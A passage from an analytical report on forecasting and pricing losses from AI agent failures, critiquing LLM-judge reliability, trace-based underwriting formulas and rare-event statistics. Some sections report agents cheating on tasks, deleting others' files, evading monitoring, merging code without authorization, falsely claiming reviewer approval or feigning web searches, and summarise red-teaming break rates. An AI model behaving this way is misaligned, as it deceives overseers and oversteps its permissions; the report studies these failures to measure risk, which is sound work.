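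So the weight of 4 gives the most stable ranking, but that ranking is wrong when losses are measured in dollars. This is a problem because weights are often chosen for stability. *First, do NOHARM* chose the combination of weights that kept rankings most stable, and stability was one of the two criteria that Freitag and colleagues used. Stability is useful on a leaderboard because a different sample of tasks is less likely to change the order, but it isn't evidence that the weights reflect costs. When rare errors cause most of the loss, a ranking with accurate weights will be noisy unless the test is much larger.

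### Whether a language model can grade severity

Weighting errors by how serious they are only helps if the judge catches them. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service conversations on tau2-bench, a later version of τ-bench, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini pass or fail each transcript. When asked twice about the same conversation, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. It passed 92% of the conversations that the benchmark failed.

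Im and a colleague also labelled 120 of the conversations by hand. In 11 of them, the agent had wrongly changed the database, such as by cancelling a booking when the airline's policy didn't allow it. The judge passed all 11, and a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6. When Im gave Sol the policy document, it caught all 11, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the labellers considered fully correct.

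This experiment tested pass or fail verdicts, not severity grades, but it is still relevant because an error that the judge misses gets no weight. The missed errors also resemble agent A's most expensive ones. If a judge missed A's serious errors as often as Sol missed errors without the policy, the estimated annual loss from them would fall from $1 million to about $455,000.

A simple rule tested by Im did better on these cases than any of the judges. It failed a conversation if the database changed when the task didn't call for a change, or stayed the same when the task did. The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes and wrongly failed only 2 of the 55 correct conversations. However, someone has to specify in advance which requests should lead to a change, and the rule can't detect a change with the wrong content. It would pass a refund of the wrong amount, for instance, and wrong charges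 and refunds were the most common violation in the Princeton tests. The rule is therefore best used alongside a judge.

Judging whether the agent complied with policy is difficult partly because people disagree too. Im and the colleague initially agreed in 65% of cases, and in 74% after a meeting to align their criteria. Labeling every conversation compliant would have matched their final labels about as well as any of the automatic methods did.

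Judges do much better on narrow questions. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests agents on software design, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of specific criteria, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared judges with human annotators on 200 examples of coding agents' work. They agreed strongly on checks such as whether the agent had read the right files, but less on whether it had followed its instructions, which required the judge to track every action through a long log.

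Simple agreement rates can be misleading when errors are rare. A judge that passed all of agent A's tasks would agree with a perfect grader 97.9% of the time but find none of the errors. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That judge's kappa would be 0. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health conversations, a model's severity grades matched experts' verdicts of harmful or harmless 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) recommends measures like kappa for this reason. Clear criteria can raise kappa considerably. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge notes on what the agent had to achieve in each task and reported kappas of 0.84–0.92, although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement.

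Judges also differ in how strict they are. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026) had several models rate the same aspect of coding agents' behaviour from 1 to 4, and their average ratings ranged from 2.63 to 3.65. In *FUSE* (2026), a study of dangerous capabilities, the judge ranked cases in roughly the same order as human experts but gave noticeably higher scores. It understated the danger most in the agent traces that the experts considered least safe. With the Princeton cut-offs, a judge that is two points too lenient scores a 9 as a 7, which halves the weight of a serious error.

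How much a judge's strictness matters depends on how the grades are used. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay marking, found that strictness clearly affected absolute scores, but could not show that it changed which judges ranked best. Similarly, a judge that is equally lenient with every agent may put them in the right order. Leniency is a bigger problem for a loss forecast, which depends on the absolute number of serious errors.

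Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that LLM judges can be unreliable and want to add metrics validated by people. Human review works best when it concentrates on risky actions. Suppose a judge misses half of agent A's serious errors, leaving one or two among the more than 2,900 tasks it passes. A reviewer who rechecked 100 of those tasks at random would have about a 5% chance of finding a missed error. Checking every task in which the agent deleted a record or issued a large refund would take less time and find far more of the expensive mistakes.

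## Putting a dollar figure on what an agent did

Deletions and large refunds show a reviewer where to look for expensive mistakes, and they can also help estimate what a task is likely to cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* uses them in a pricing method called trace-economic underwriting. (Underwriting means judging a risk and setting the terms for covering it.) The method scores how dangerous each action in a trace was, combines the scores into a probability of failure, and multiplies that by the money at stake. It uses only fixed rules, with no language model as judge, so an insurer or customer can see why a trace got its price and replace any number they disagree with.

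### Scoring each action

Software first sorts the agent's actions into classes such as reading, writing, running commands, sending messages, changing a database, making payments and deleting. It looks for keywords in the tool names and arguments, which sometimes produces the wrong class. For example, a coding trace can end up in the financial class because it contains financial words.

Each action then gets five scores. Irreversibility runs from 0 to 1. Blast radius measures how many files, records or services the action affects, on a logarithmic scale. Uncertainty measures how much the agent's choices would vary if it faced the same step several times. Timing depends on how far into the task the action comes, and attribution on how clearly the logs would show that the agent caused any harm. The formula combines them as follows:

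action score = irreversibility × (w₁ × S(blast radius) + w₂ × uncertainty + w₃ × timing + w₄ × attribution)

S is the logistic function, S(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The four weights add up to 1 and depend on the type of work. In coding, blast radius has the largest weight, 0.35, because one bad edit can affect a whole system. In financial work, attribution has a weight of 0.5.

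Irreversibility multiplies everything else, so an action that only reads data always scores 0. These are some of the default values:

| Action | Irreversibility |
|---|---|
| Reading, searching or a trial run of a query | 0.00 |
| Editing a file under version control | 0.10 |
| Adding to a database, with rollback available | 0.20 |
| Editing a file with no saved versions | 0.60 |
| Deleting something, with a way to restore it | 0.70 |
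| Sending an email | 0.80 |
| Completing a financial transaction | 0.90 |
| Deleting something permanently | 1.00 |

The customer record that the invented support agent deleted would score 0.70 if the company could restore it and 1.00 if it couldn't. Companies are supposed to replace the defaults with values that reflect their own backups and approval steps.

Some of the other inputs are harder to justify. Clear logs make it easier to prove that the agent caused a loss, but they don't make the loss more likely. Yet a high attribution score raises the action score, which in turn raises the probability of failure. The timing rules also conflict, because the formula gives later actions a higher score while the paper's scoring guide gives more weight to earlier irreversible actions.

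### From a trace score to a claim

The trace score is a weighted average of the mean action score and the CVaR, which here means the average score of the most dangerous actions. The CVaR keeps one destructive command from being averaged away among dozens of harmless reads. In the paper's worked example, the mean has a weight of 0.6 and the CVaR, which should cover the worst 20% of actions, has a weight of 0.4.

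Another logistic function turns the trace score R into a probability of failure:

p = S(a × R + b)

The default settings, a = 6 and b = −3, need adjusting before anyone uses them for a forecast. A trace that contains only reads has R = 0, which gives a failure probability of 4.7%. On the invented company's 200,000 tasks, that would mean about 9,500 failures a year from an agent that never changed anything, more than twice as many as agent A makes. According to the paper, users should fit a and b to a small set of traces with known outcomes from their own line of work.

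Refitting can correct the overall rate, but the score still measures how dangerous an action was, not whether it was a mistake. If Agent A used the same tool to refund the same amount at the same point in the task, the trace would get the same score whether the refund went to the right customer or the wrong one.

The last step brings in the contract:

expected claim = p × v × average of min(max(severity − deductible, 0), limit)

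The expression after "average of" subtracts the deductible from the loss and caps the result at the policy limit. The factor v, between 0 and 1, discounts claims that would be hard to prove. If v were 0.9, the $3,000 that the insurer would pay for agent A's deleted record would count as $2,700. With one such error per 1,000 tasks, the expected claim would be $2.70 per task, or $540,000 a year, compared with $600,000 without the discount.

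The method gets its asset values from the paper's four customer profiles. The deductible is 5% of the customer's assets, up to $2,000, and the limit is 80% of the assets, but at least $5,000. Applying those rules to each profile's average assets gives these terms:

| Profile | Average assets | Production exposure | Cost of one human review | Deductible | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | $2,000 | 0.05 | $20 | $100 | $5,000 |
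| Support | $12,000 | 0.45 | $45 | $600 | $9,600 |
| Coding | $35,000 | 0.35 | $80 | $1,750 | $28,000 |
| Financial | $250,000 | 0.65 | $220 | $2,000 | $200,000 |

Production exposure reflects how much of the work involves live systems. The method calculates the review cost from wages and the time a short check would take, and uses it to decide when a check is worth paying for.

A trace exists only after the agent has started work, so the method begins with a standard price for the type of task and updates it after each action. This may suit an insurer that monitors tasks as they happen, but a company setting a yearly budget would have to price a sample of past traces and assume future ones will be similar.

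### The DataSync example

The paper works through one trace, called DataSync, in full. A coding agent has to fix how a program reads dates and then run a migration (a script that rewrites existing records) on a live database. It takes ten actions: six reads, one edit, one test run, the migration and a final check. It runs the migration without doing a trial run first.

Only the edit and the migration change anything. The edit scores 0.081. With the coding weights, the migration's score is:

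0.90 × (0.35 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.90) = 0.621

The mean over all ten actions is 0.070. The paper gives the CVaR as 0.621, so the trace score is 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290, and the failure probability is 0.221. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium adds 5% to the expected loss, 30% of the CVaR of the dollar loss and a $50 administration fee:

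1.05 × $6,453 + 0.3 × $18,327 + $50 = $12,324

The arithmetic is correct, but 0.621 is the score of the single worst action, which doesn't match the paper's definition of the tail. The worst 20% of ten actions is two actions, the migration and the edit, and their average score is 0.351.

| | Worst single action | Worst 20% of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Tail term | 0.621 | 0.351 |
| Trace score | 0.290 | 0.183 |
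| Failure probability | 0.221 | 0.130 |
| Expected loss | $6,453 | about $3,780 |

The expected loss falls by 41%, although the agent, the database and the customer are the same. The choice can also determine whether anyone stops the migration. In the example, the method requires a review when the failure probability exceeds 0.15 and the current action's irreversibility exceeds 0.5. When the agent reaches the migration, the trace has nine actions, and 20% of nine is 1.8. If the software rounds this down to one action, the failure probability is 0.226 and the migration stops for review, but if it rounds up to two, the probability is about 0.133 and the migration goes ahead.

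The single worst action may be the better choice, even though it departs from the definition. If the agent had read ten more files before starting, the worst 20% would be four actions, two of them harmless reads. The expected loss would then fall to about $2,300, compared with about $5,850 using the single worst action. An agent that reads more files may be more careful, but the method provides no evidence of that, and the migration could do just as much damage.

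The premium also depends on the CVaR at 95%, which is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The paper gives an approximate value of $18,327 without showing how it got it. This is too low, because failures happen in 22% of cases and cost $29,200 on average, so the worst 5% of cases must all be failures and cost at least that much on average. Using $29,200 would raise the premium to at least $15,586. Also correcting the trace score would lower it to about $12,780, which is close to the published premium only because the two corrections nearly cancel.

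Leaving out the deductible and limit matters much less. With the default coding terms, the insurer would pay $27,450 of a $29,200 loss, and the expected claim would be about $6,070 before any discount for attribution.

The formula also responds weakly to blast radius. The migration's action score would be 0.56 if it affected nothing and 0.72 if it affected everything. The size of the damage therefore has to come almost entirely from the dollar amount at stake, which somebody must estimate separately.

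Despite these problems, the calculation can help a company compare safeguards. If the migration had a rollback and an irreversibility of 0.20, the expected loss would fall from $6,453 to about $2,040, using the single worst action in both cases. About $1,400 of the remaining loss comes from the 4.7% failure probability that every trace starts with. A company could reasonably conclude the rollback is valuable, but it shouldn't treat the $4,400 saving as a measurement.

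### What the simulated pricing test measured

Trace-based pricing cut the average error from $17,700 to $569 on five simulated portfolios of 5,000 tasks each. In these simulations, one hidden failure probability per task determined both the trace and the loss. Irreversibility, for instance, was about 0.8 times that probability plus noise, and the simulator produced uncertainty and attribution similarly. The target loss was the same probability multiplied by the average cost of a failure in that type of work.

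Researchers who reconstruct objects from scattered waves use the term "inverse crime" for testing a method on data made with the same model the method uses. Wirgin (2018), in *The inverse crime*, defends the practice up to a point, because it can reveal that a problem has several solutions even under ideal conditions. But it doesn't show how well the method will work when the model is wrong. In one of Wirgin's examples, the method assumes a straight line but the data come from a curve, and the error grows with the curvature. The pricing error on real claims would similarly depend on how much real agents differ from the simulated ones, which this test doesn't measure.

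A simulation in the paper's appendix also makes the $569 harder to interpret. Across 30 random seeds, trace-based pricing was wrong by $4,300 on average, which the paper describes as more than 95% of the way to the lowest error that the traces allow. But $569 is less than a seventh of $4,300, so the pricing rule in the main test must have had better information or an easier set of losses. The paper lists "expected loss" as one of that rule's inputs, along with the trace score and the largest exposure at any step. If the expected loss comes from the same rules as the loss that the method has to predict, the method starts with something close to the answer.

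The comparison may also make the single-price method look worse than it should. That method's price includes a percentage markup and a charge for unusually bad years, but the test compares the price with the expected loss alone. If every task had an expected loss of $100 and the insurer charged $130, the test would record a $30 error even though the insurer had estimated the loss perfectly. The description of the trace-based price doesn't mention a charge for bad years.

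It is hard to tell how much the extra charges inflated the $17,700. The paper reports that under a single price, low-risk customers would overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while financial customers would underpay by up to $55,000. Those amounts fit a price of about $19,900 with no extra charges, which is the average of the expected losses for the four types of work ($75,200, $2,900, $1,300 and $300). But that price would have an average error of about $27,600 on those four figures, and no single price could get the error below $19,100, so the $17,700 must come from a portfolio with a different mix or scale of losses. Measuring how much the extra charges contributed would require rerunning the test without them.

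The simulations give some indication of which scores matter within the model. With all five scores, the estimated failure probabilities had a rank correlation of 0.948 with the hidden ones, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. Without irreversibility, the correlation fell to 0.751, while a version with only irreversibility and blast radius still reached 0.921. This is partly a result of the design, since irreversibility multiplies everything else. Yet removing irreversibility also reduced the dollar error by 40%. The paper attributes this to the linear regression that turned scores into prices, which can't fit the roughly squared relationship that the multiplication creates. That explanation is plausible, and it means that a score can put tasks in nearly the right order and still be a poor basis for setting prices.

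### Real coding traces with invented losses

The paper also tested the method on traces from *SWE-smith*, a toolkit for training coding agents. Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) planted bugs in 128 open-source Python repositories by having a language model rewrite functions, altering code automatically, undoing earlier changes and combining several bugs into one task. They kept only the bugs that broke at least one existing test, which left about 50,000 tasks. Agents then tried to repair a sample of these by editing files and running commands, with a limit of 75 steps and $2 per attempt. They succeeded in 36% of 17,906 attempts.

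These traces record what real agents did, but no customer depended on the code. When an attempt failed, the bug remained and the only loss was the computing time. Researchers can use the traces to test whether the risk score predicts failed repairs, but not to estimate how much money a failure would lose.

Even on failed repairs, the score did only moderately well. As noted earlier, it ranked a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time. This figure is called the AUC, and the paper compared it with the AUC of other methods.

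| Method, on 5,000 traces | AUC |
|---|---|
| Neural network that reads the sequence of tool calls | 0.676 |
| Simple model based on which tools the agent used | 0.658 |
| Risk model with fitted settings | 0.637 |
| Trace score alone | 0.548 |
| Guessing | 0.500 |

The paper describes the risk model's AUC of 0.637 as 94% of the neural network's, but random guessing would score 74% on that measure. The more useful comparison, given in an appendix, is that the risk model achieves 78% of the network's improvement over guessing.

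A bigger concern is the difference between the fitted model's AUC of 0.637 and the trace score's 0.548. According to the paper, the fitted model takes the trace score and adjusts only a and b. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which that adjustment can't change, except to reverse it if a is negative. So the adjustment can't explain the higher AUC, which must come from a model that uses more information than the published trace score, perhaps with different weights on its components. Given one failed task and one that didn't fail, the score as the formulas define it picks out the failed one about 55% of the time.

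The score's weakness on this task is unsurprising. An agent has to edit files to fix a bug, so successful attempts also contain risky actions. The score also lacked one of its five components, because measuring uncertainty requires several attempts at the same step and the logs had only one. An insurer may still prefer a weaker score that it can explain to a customer, but the simple model based on tool use did better, and the paper rates that model as partly interpretable.

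The fitted settings need particular care for a support agent. In a small trial on τ-bench, the relationship between the score and failure could reverse, because some tasks failed when the airline's or shop's policy stopped the agent from acting. A model fitted to such results would rate an agent that wrongly refuses a refund as riskier than one that deletes a customer's record. A company forecasting losses should instead fit the model to costly failures, but the invented company has only three serious errors to fit it to, all from agent A.

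### Prices for a new kind of customer

The paper also tested whether the pricing method works for customers whose profiles weren't used to set the prices. It assigned the four customer profiles to 1,000 SWE-smith traces, set prices using three of the profiles, and tested those prices on the fourth.

| Profile left out | Error with trace-based price | Error with a single price | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|
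| Financial | $1,890 | $6,080 | 41 |
| Coding | $271 | $4,067 | 709 |
| Support | $154 | $2,322 | 88 |
| Read-only | $10 | $2,558 | 162 |

The method does more than memorize an average price for each profile. But the losses in this test come from the paper's own rules, so the errors measure how closely the prices match those rules. The financial result is the weakest. It is based on only 41 traces, all from a dataset about repairing code, so it provides little evidence about agents that make payments.

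The comparison also favors the trace-based method because it uses the new customer's asset exposure, while the single-price method doesn't. The paper included a third method that prices by customer profile and type of task, but it had no data on the new profile, so it fell back on the general average and made exactly the same errors as the single price. A better test would compare the full method with one that uses the customer's assets but not the trace. The difference between them would show what the trace adds, and it might be much smaller than the gap in the paper, given how weakly the trace score predicts failure.

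### What the expert audit checked

There were no real claims to compare with, so experts judged whether the rules gave sensible results. They reviewed 300 SWE-smith traces and accepted the economic labels for 295 unchanged. The sample included every high-risk and low-risk trace, plus medium-risk traces chosen partly because they had a nonzero claim or an unresolved outcome.

The experts fully agreed with the explanation for the loss in only 161 traces (53.7%). They marked the rest as partly right and rejected none. Their agreement on whether a trace was low, medium or high risk was 92.7%.

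The reviewers also worked from a sheet that already contained suggested labels, and a second expert confirmed all of them. People often accept a reasonable suggestion they wouldn't have come up with themselves. When Im and a colleague labelled customer-service conversations by hand, they initially agreed on only 65% of them, even though they were judging a simpler question. A stronger audit would have the experts estimate each loss before seeing the method's answer, then compare the two amounts.

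The paper acknowledges that its audit supports the validity of the labels but not the size of the losses, which rests on scenarios and a rough check against public incidents. It presents its results as evidence about which pricing policies do better, not as final insurance rates. It also notes that most of its real traces involve coding, while demand for insurance may be strongest in finance, healthcare and support.

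The paper randomly varied the severities, review costs, claim discounts and action classes 500 times within fixed bounds, and reports that its conclusions held. This makes it less likely that one badly chosen number produced the ranking of policies. But because of the bounds, the check doesn't cover the possibility that real losses are, say, ten times larger than the scenarios assume.

### Pricing a transaction instead of a trace

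The Agentic Risk Standard, a set of rules for paying AI agents, offers a simpler way to price a failure. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, designed it for tasks in which a customer has to hand over money before seeing the result, such as a currency exchange. An underwriter promises to repay the customer if the task fails. In return, the customer pays a premium, and the company that provides the agent may have to deposit collateral, which it loses if the agent fails. The premium is:

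premium = p × (amount − collateral) × (1 + loading)

The loading covers the underwriter's costs, capital and profit. The required collateral rises with the estimated failure probability p, from almost nothing for a safe task to almost the full amount for a very risky one. For an example $10 currency exchange, the collateral is $1 and the premium is $0.20. With no loading, that premium would imply a failure probability of about 2.2%.

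This approach makes severity easy to estimate, because the most the customer can lose is the amount handed over. It works less well for a deleted customer record, which has no agreed price. Hua and colleagues leave the estimation of p and of less clear-cut losses to separate risk models, and they consider this estimation the main obstacle to using the standard. Trace-economic underwriting is an attempt to provide those estimates, so the two approaches could work together.

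*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* criticizes the standard's formula for charging too little. It calculates a premium of about $3,732 for DataSync, well below the expected loss of $6,453. But the underwriter wouldn't have to cover the whole loss, because the agent's provider also puts down a deposit. With no loading, a premium of $3,732 implies a deposit of about $12,300, which would leave the underwriter with an expected loss equal to the premium.

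A fairer criticism is that the formula has no separate charge for very bad outcomes, so the loading has to cover them. Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 transactions and found that an underwriter with perfect knowledge of the failure probabilities still lost $1,412 overall with no loading, but gained $3,419 with a 10% loading. When the loading rose from zero to 100%, the share of customers who bought cover fell from 45% to 13%, and the reduction in customers' losses fell from 61% to 24%. The researchers chose the simulation's failure rates and rules of behaviour and did not try to match a real market.

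In the same simulation, an underwriter that recognized none of the risk lost $67,483. An underwriter can also easily overestimate the risk when failures are rare. The simulation calculates the underwriter's estimate as p × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − p) × false-positive rate, where p is the true failure rate. Agent A makes a serious error in one task out of 1,000. If an underwriter caught all of these errors but wrongly flagged 1% of the other tasks, its estimate would be about 1.1%, or eleven times the true rate. On 200,000 tasks, it would forecast a yearly loss of $11 million instead of $1 million.

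## Estimating how often rare and costly failures happen

Even if a grader labelled all 3,000 of agent A's test tasks correctly, a different sample of tasks could easily have produced one serious error or six instead of three.

### How uncertain a count of three is

A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible rates. The lower end is the rate at which a test of 3,000 tasks would produce three or more serious errors only 2.5% of the time, about one error in 4,850 tasks. The upper end is the rate at which the test would produce three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, about one in 342. At 200,000 tasks a year, the range is about 41 to 585 serious errors a year. At $5,000 each, they would cost between $0.2 million and $2.9 million.

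A's 60 minor errors give a much narrower range, about 3,100 to 5,100 a year, or $0.12 million to $0.21 million. The test therefore gives the least precise estimates for the errors that cost the most. The company would need to see roughly 100 serious errors to estimate their rate to within about 20%. At A's apparent rate, that would take 100,000 tasks, or half a year's work.

### When a test finds no failures

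Now suppose the company worries about a catastrophic failure, such as the agent wiping the whole customer database, and the test shows none. If the true rate is p, the chance of one clean task is 1 − p, and the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the tasks are independent. The highest rate that the test can't exclude with 95% confidence is the one that would still give a clean result 5% of the time:

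(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean, independent tasks | Highest rate not excluded | Failures still possible in 200,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 2,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 |

These are only upper bounds. The agent might never wipe the database, but 3,000 clean tasks can't rule out 200 such failures a year. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million clean tasks, which is fifteen years of the company's work. Even at that rate, a failure that cost $5 million would add $1 million a year to the expected loss, as much as all of A's serious errors.

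The rule also implies that agent B could be making up to 200 serious errors a year, which would raise its expected loss from $320,000 to $1.32 million, above the estimate for A. If both agents made serious errors at the same rate, a test that found three in total would find all three in A's results one time in eight. The resampling exercise described earlier couldn't account for serious errors that B didn't make in the test, because it drew only from the test results. The evidence still favors B, but less strongly than the resampling suggests.

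### Performance evaluations and red teaming

More testing of the same kind is often too expensive, so evaluators use performance evaluations to estimate how often failures happen and red teaming to estimate how severe they are. Trout and colleagues want evaluators to build each performance evaluation for one system. It might measure how reliably the system uses its tools in typical workflows or whether the system's performance gets worse over a long conversation. The output resembles an actuarial table, with a rate for each type of failure, but the rates come from simulated work instead of past claims.

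Trout and colleagues compare red teaming to crash testing. Testers look for the most sensitive data they can get an agent to leak, or the largest unauthorized payment they can get it to send. They should keep trying over many turns, since an agent that refuses the first request may comply by the tenth. Insurers can then estimate the cost of these failures from similar mistakes by people, such as a data breach caused by an employee.

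A successful attack proves that a loss of at least that size is possible, but testers who find nothing worse can't rule out a larger loss, because they may not have tried the right attack. Trout and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that this process bounds the upper end of severity.

Deliberate search can overrepresent rare failures, since it can find ones that would almost never happen by themselves. In a 2026 post on its alignment science blog, Anthropic says that the importance of such a finding depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there. It also warns that differences between models may partly reflect how well the testers' set-up suited each one.

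Converting an attack success rate to a yearly frequency requires knowing how many attacks a company will face each year. Public red-teaming figures in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI safety testing company Gray Swan, include 157,308 successful breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%. At that rate, a company facing ten attempts a year would expect 0.28 successes, and one facing 10,000 would expect 280.

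Even that calculation assumes real attackers resemble the competitors. Only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 successes each. The chance of succeeding at least once also rises with the number of attempts. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who tried 25 times would have a 51% chance of at least one success, and someone who tried 100 times would have a 94% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a method that works can reuse it until the company notices.

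### Rates without exposure, and counts without rates

Gray Swan also measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks when nobody is attacking them. In December 2026, its tracker showed cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% of runs by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%).

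A company can't multiply these rates by 200,000 tasks to get a forecast, because each rate is an average over 25 equally weighted scenarios, and the company's real work may include some of those situations every day and others never. The rates also don't include costs. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using. The other team might lose a few minutes rebuilding the file, or it might miss a release. The tracker can help a company decide which models to test further, but the company still has to work out how often its agents would face each situation and how much each failure would cost.

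Collections of incidents don't show how often failures happen. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, 121 of them rated severe, but nobody knows how many tasks went well for each report. Pan and colleagues point out that counts can't be converted into rates without a record of exposure, which here means the number of tasks agents attempted. Severe cases make up 3.4% of the reports, but their share of all failures may be lower, because people probably complain more readily about severe failures.

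By contrast, *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for agents evading monitoring or overstating success, and found severe cases of each in about 2% of sessions. These cases include agents that merged code without authorization or claimed that a reviewer had approved it. A company with similar coding work could use 2% as a starting estimate of how often each kind of misbehaviour happens, but it would still need to find out how many of those sessions caused a loss.

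### Testing where a failure could happen

If a failure is possible only in certain tasks, the company can focus its tests on those tasks. Suppose the support agent can edit customer records in only 2% of its 200,000 tasks a year, or 4,000 tasks. A random sample of 3,000 tasks would include about 60 of these. If the company found no catastrophic edits in that sample, the rule of three would give an upper limit of one per 1,000 tasks, or 200 a year. If it instead tested 3,000 tasks in which the agent can edit records and found none, the same rate would apply to only 4,000 tasks, so the upper limit would be four a year.

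The saving depends on being sure that the other 98% of tasks are safe. Access controls can provide that assurance, but guessing which tasks look dangerous can't. If the agent can also edit records while answering a routine question, the bound of four a year doesn't cover those edits.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how likely each task was to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates the probability that each query will produce the unwanted behaviour. A query that leads to a harmful answer once in 1,000 runs will almost always look safe in a single run, but it is riskier than one that leads to a harmful answer once in a billion.

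The method uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each query's probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, fit a straight line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

Suppose, for example, that the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻³, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻². Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 3 to 2. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, to 1.33 for 10,000 queries and 0.89 for 100,000. The riskiest of 10,000 queries would then fail about 5% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

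To test this, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to get instructions for making it. They held out most of the queries and used the method to forecast the risk of the riskiest one. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the sampled queries, instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

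They also forecast how often queries would exceed a given failure probability when no query in the sample had exceeded it. These forecasts were typically off by a factor of six or seven, compared with more than 2,000 for the simpler method.

If a $1 million forecast is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the actual loss could be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. That range is still useful for a failure nobody has observed, but it is too wide for setting a price. The forecasts rest on only ten queries, so an unusual sample can distort them. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries.

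Forecasting is harder for agents than for the cases in the study. In most of the experiments, the researchers could read the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model. A company testing an agent would have to run each task many times, and even 100 runs for each of 1,000 tasks would total 100,000. Jones and colleagues tried repeated runs on a smaller scale, using chat answers instead of long tasks involving tools. In 75% of cases, those forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

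### Replaying real work before release

A company whose agent is already in use can test the next version on work that customers have sent. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for ChatGPT. The researchers took real conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

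For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the replay predicted the direction of the change much better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did (92% against 54% in cases where the two methods could be compared). Its rate estimates were usually within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. Replay had a clearer advantage when rates changed substantially, which is also when a company most needs a new forecast.

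The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. With an underestimate that large, the forecast for agent A's serious errors would be about $48,000 instead of $1 million. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

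Copying the product is harder for agents, because their actions depend on databases and files that have changed since the original trace was recorded. Running an untested agent on the live systems would risk the losses that the company wants to forecast. OpenAI instead used a language model to simulate the tools' responses, based on the original trace, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model was used to distinguish real traces from simulated ones, its error rate was 49.5%, close to that of random guessing. When the simulator lacked those aids, the error rate was 11.6%.

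The rule of three also applies to replay. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a replay of 1 million. If the invented company replayed three months of tickets, or 50,000 tasks, and found no catastrophic failures, it could still have up to 12 a year.

Another limit is that outside evaluators generally can't see private conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges. Williams and colleagues found that estimates based on WildChat, a public collection of older chats, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent private data. A company that deploys its own agent has an advantage over outside evaluators because it already has its own tickets.

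### Why a test rate may not last

The test may contain a different mix of tasks from real use. Suppose all three of agent A's serious errors came from the 300 test tasks that involved editing records, so its serious error rate on those tasks was 1%. A will make about 200 serious errors a year if such tasks also make up 10% of real work, but only about 40 if they make up 2%. In the second case, A's total expected loss will be $360,000, close to B's $320,000. The company can correct for this by estimating a separate error rate for each type of task and multiplying each rate by the number of tasks of that type it expects.

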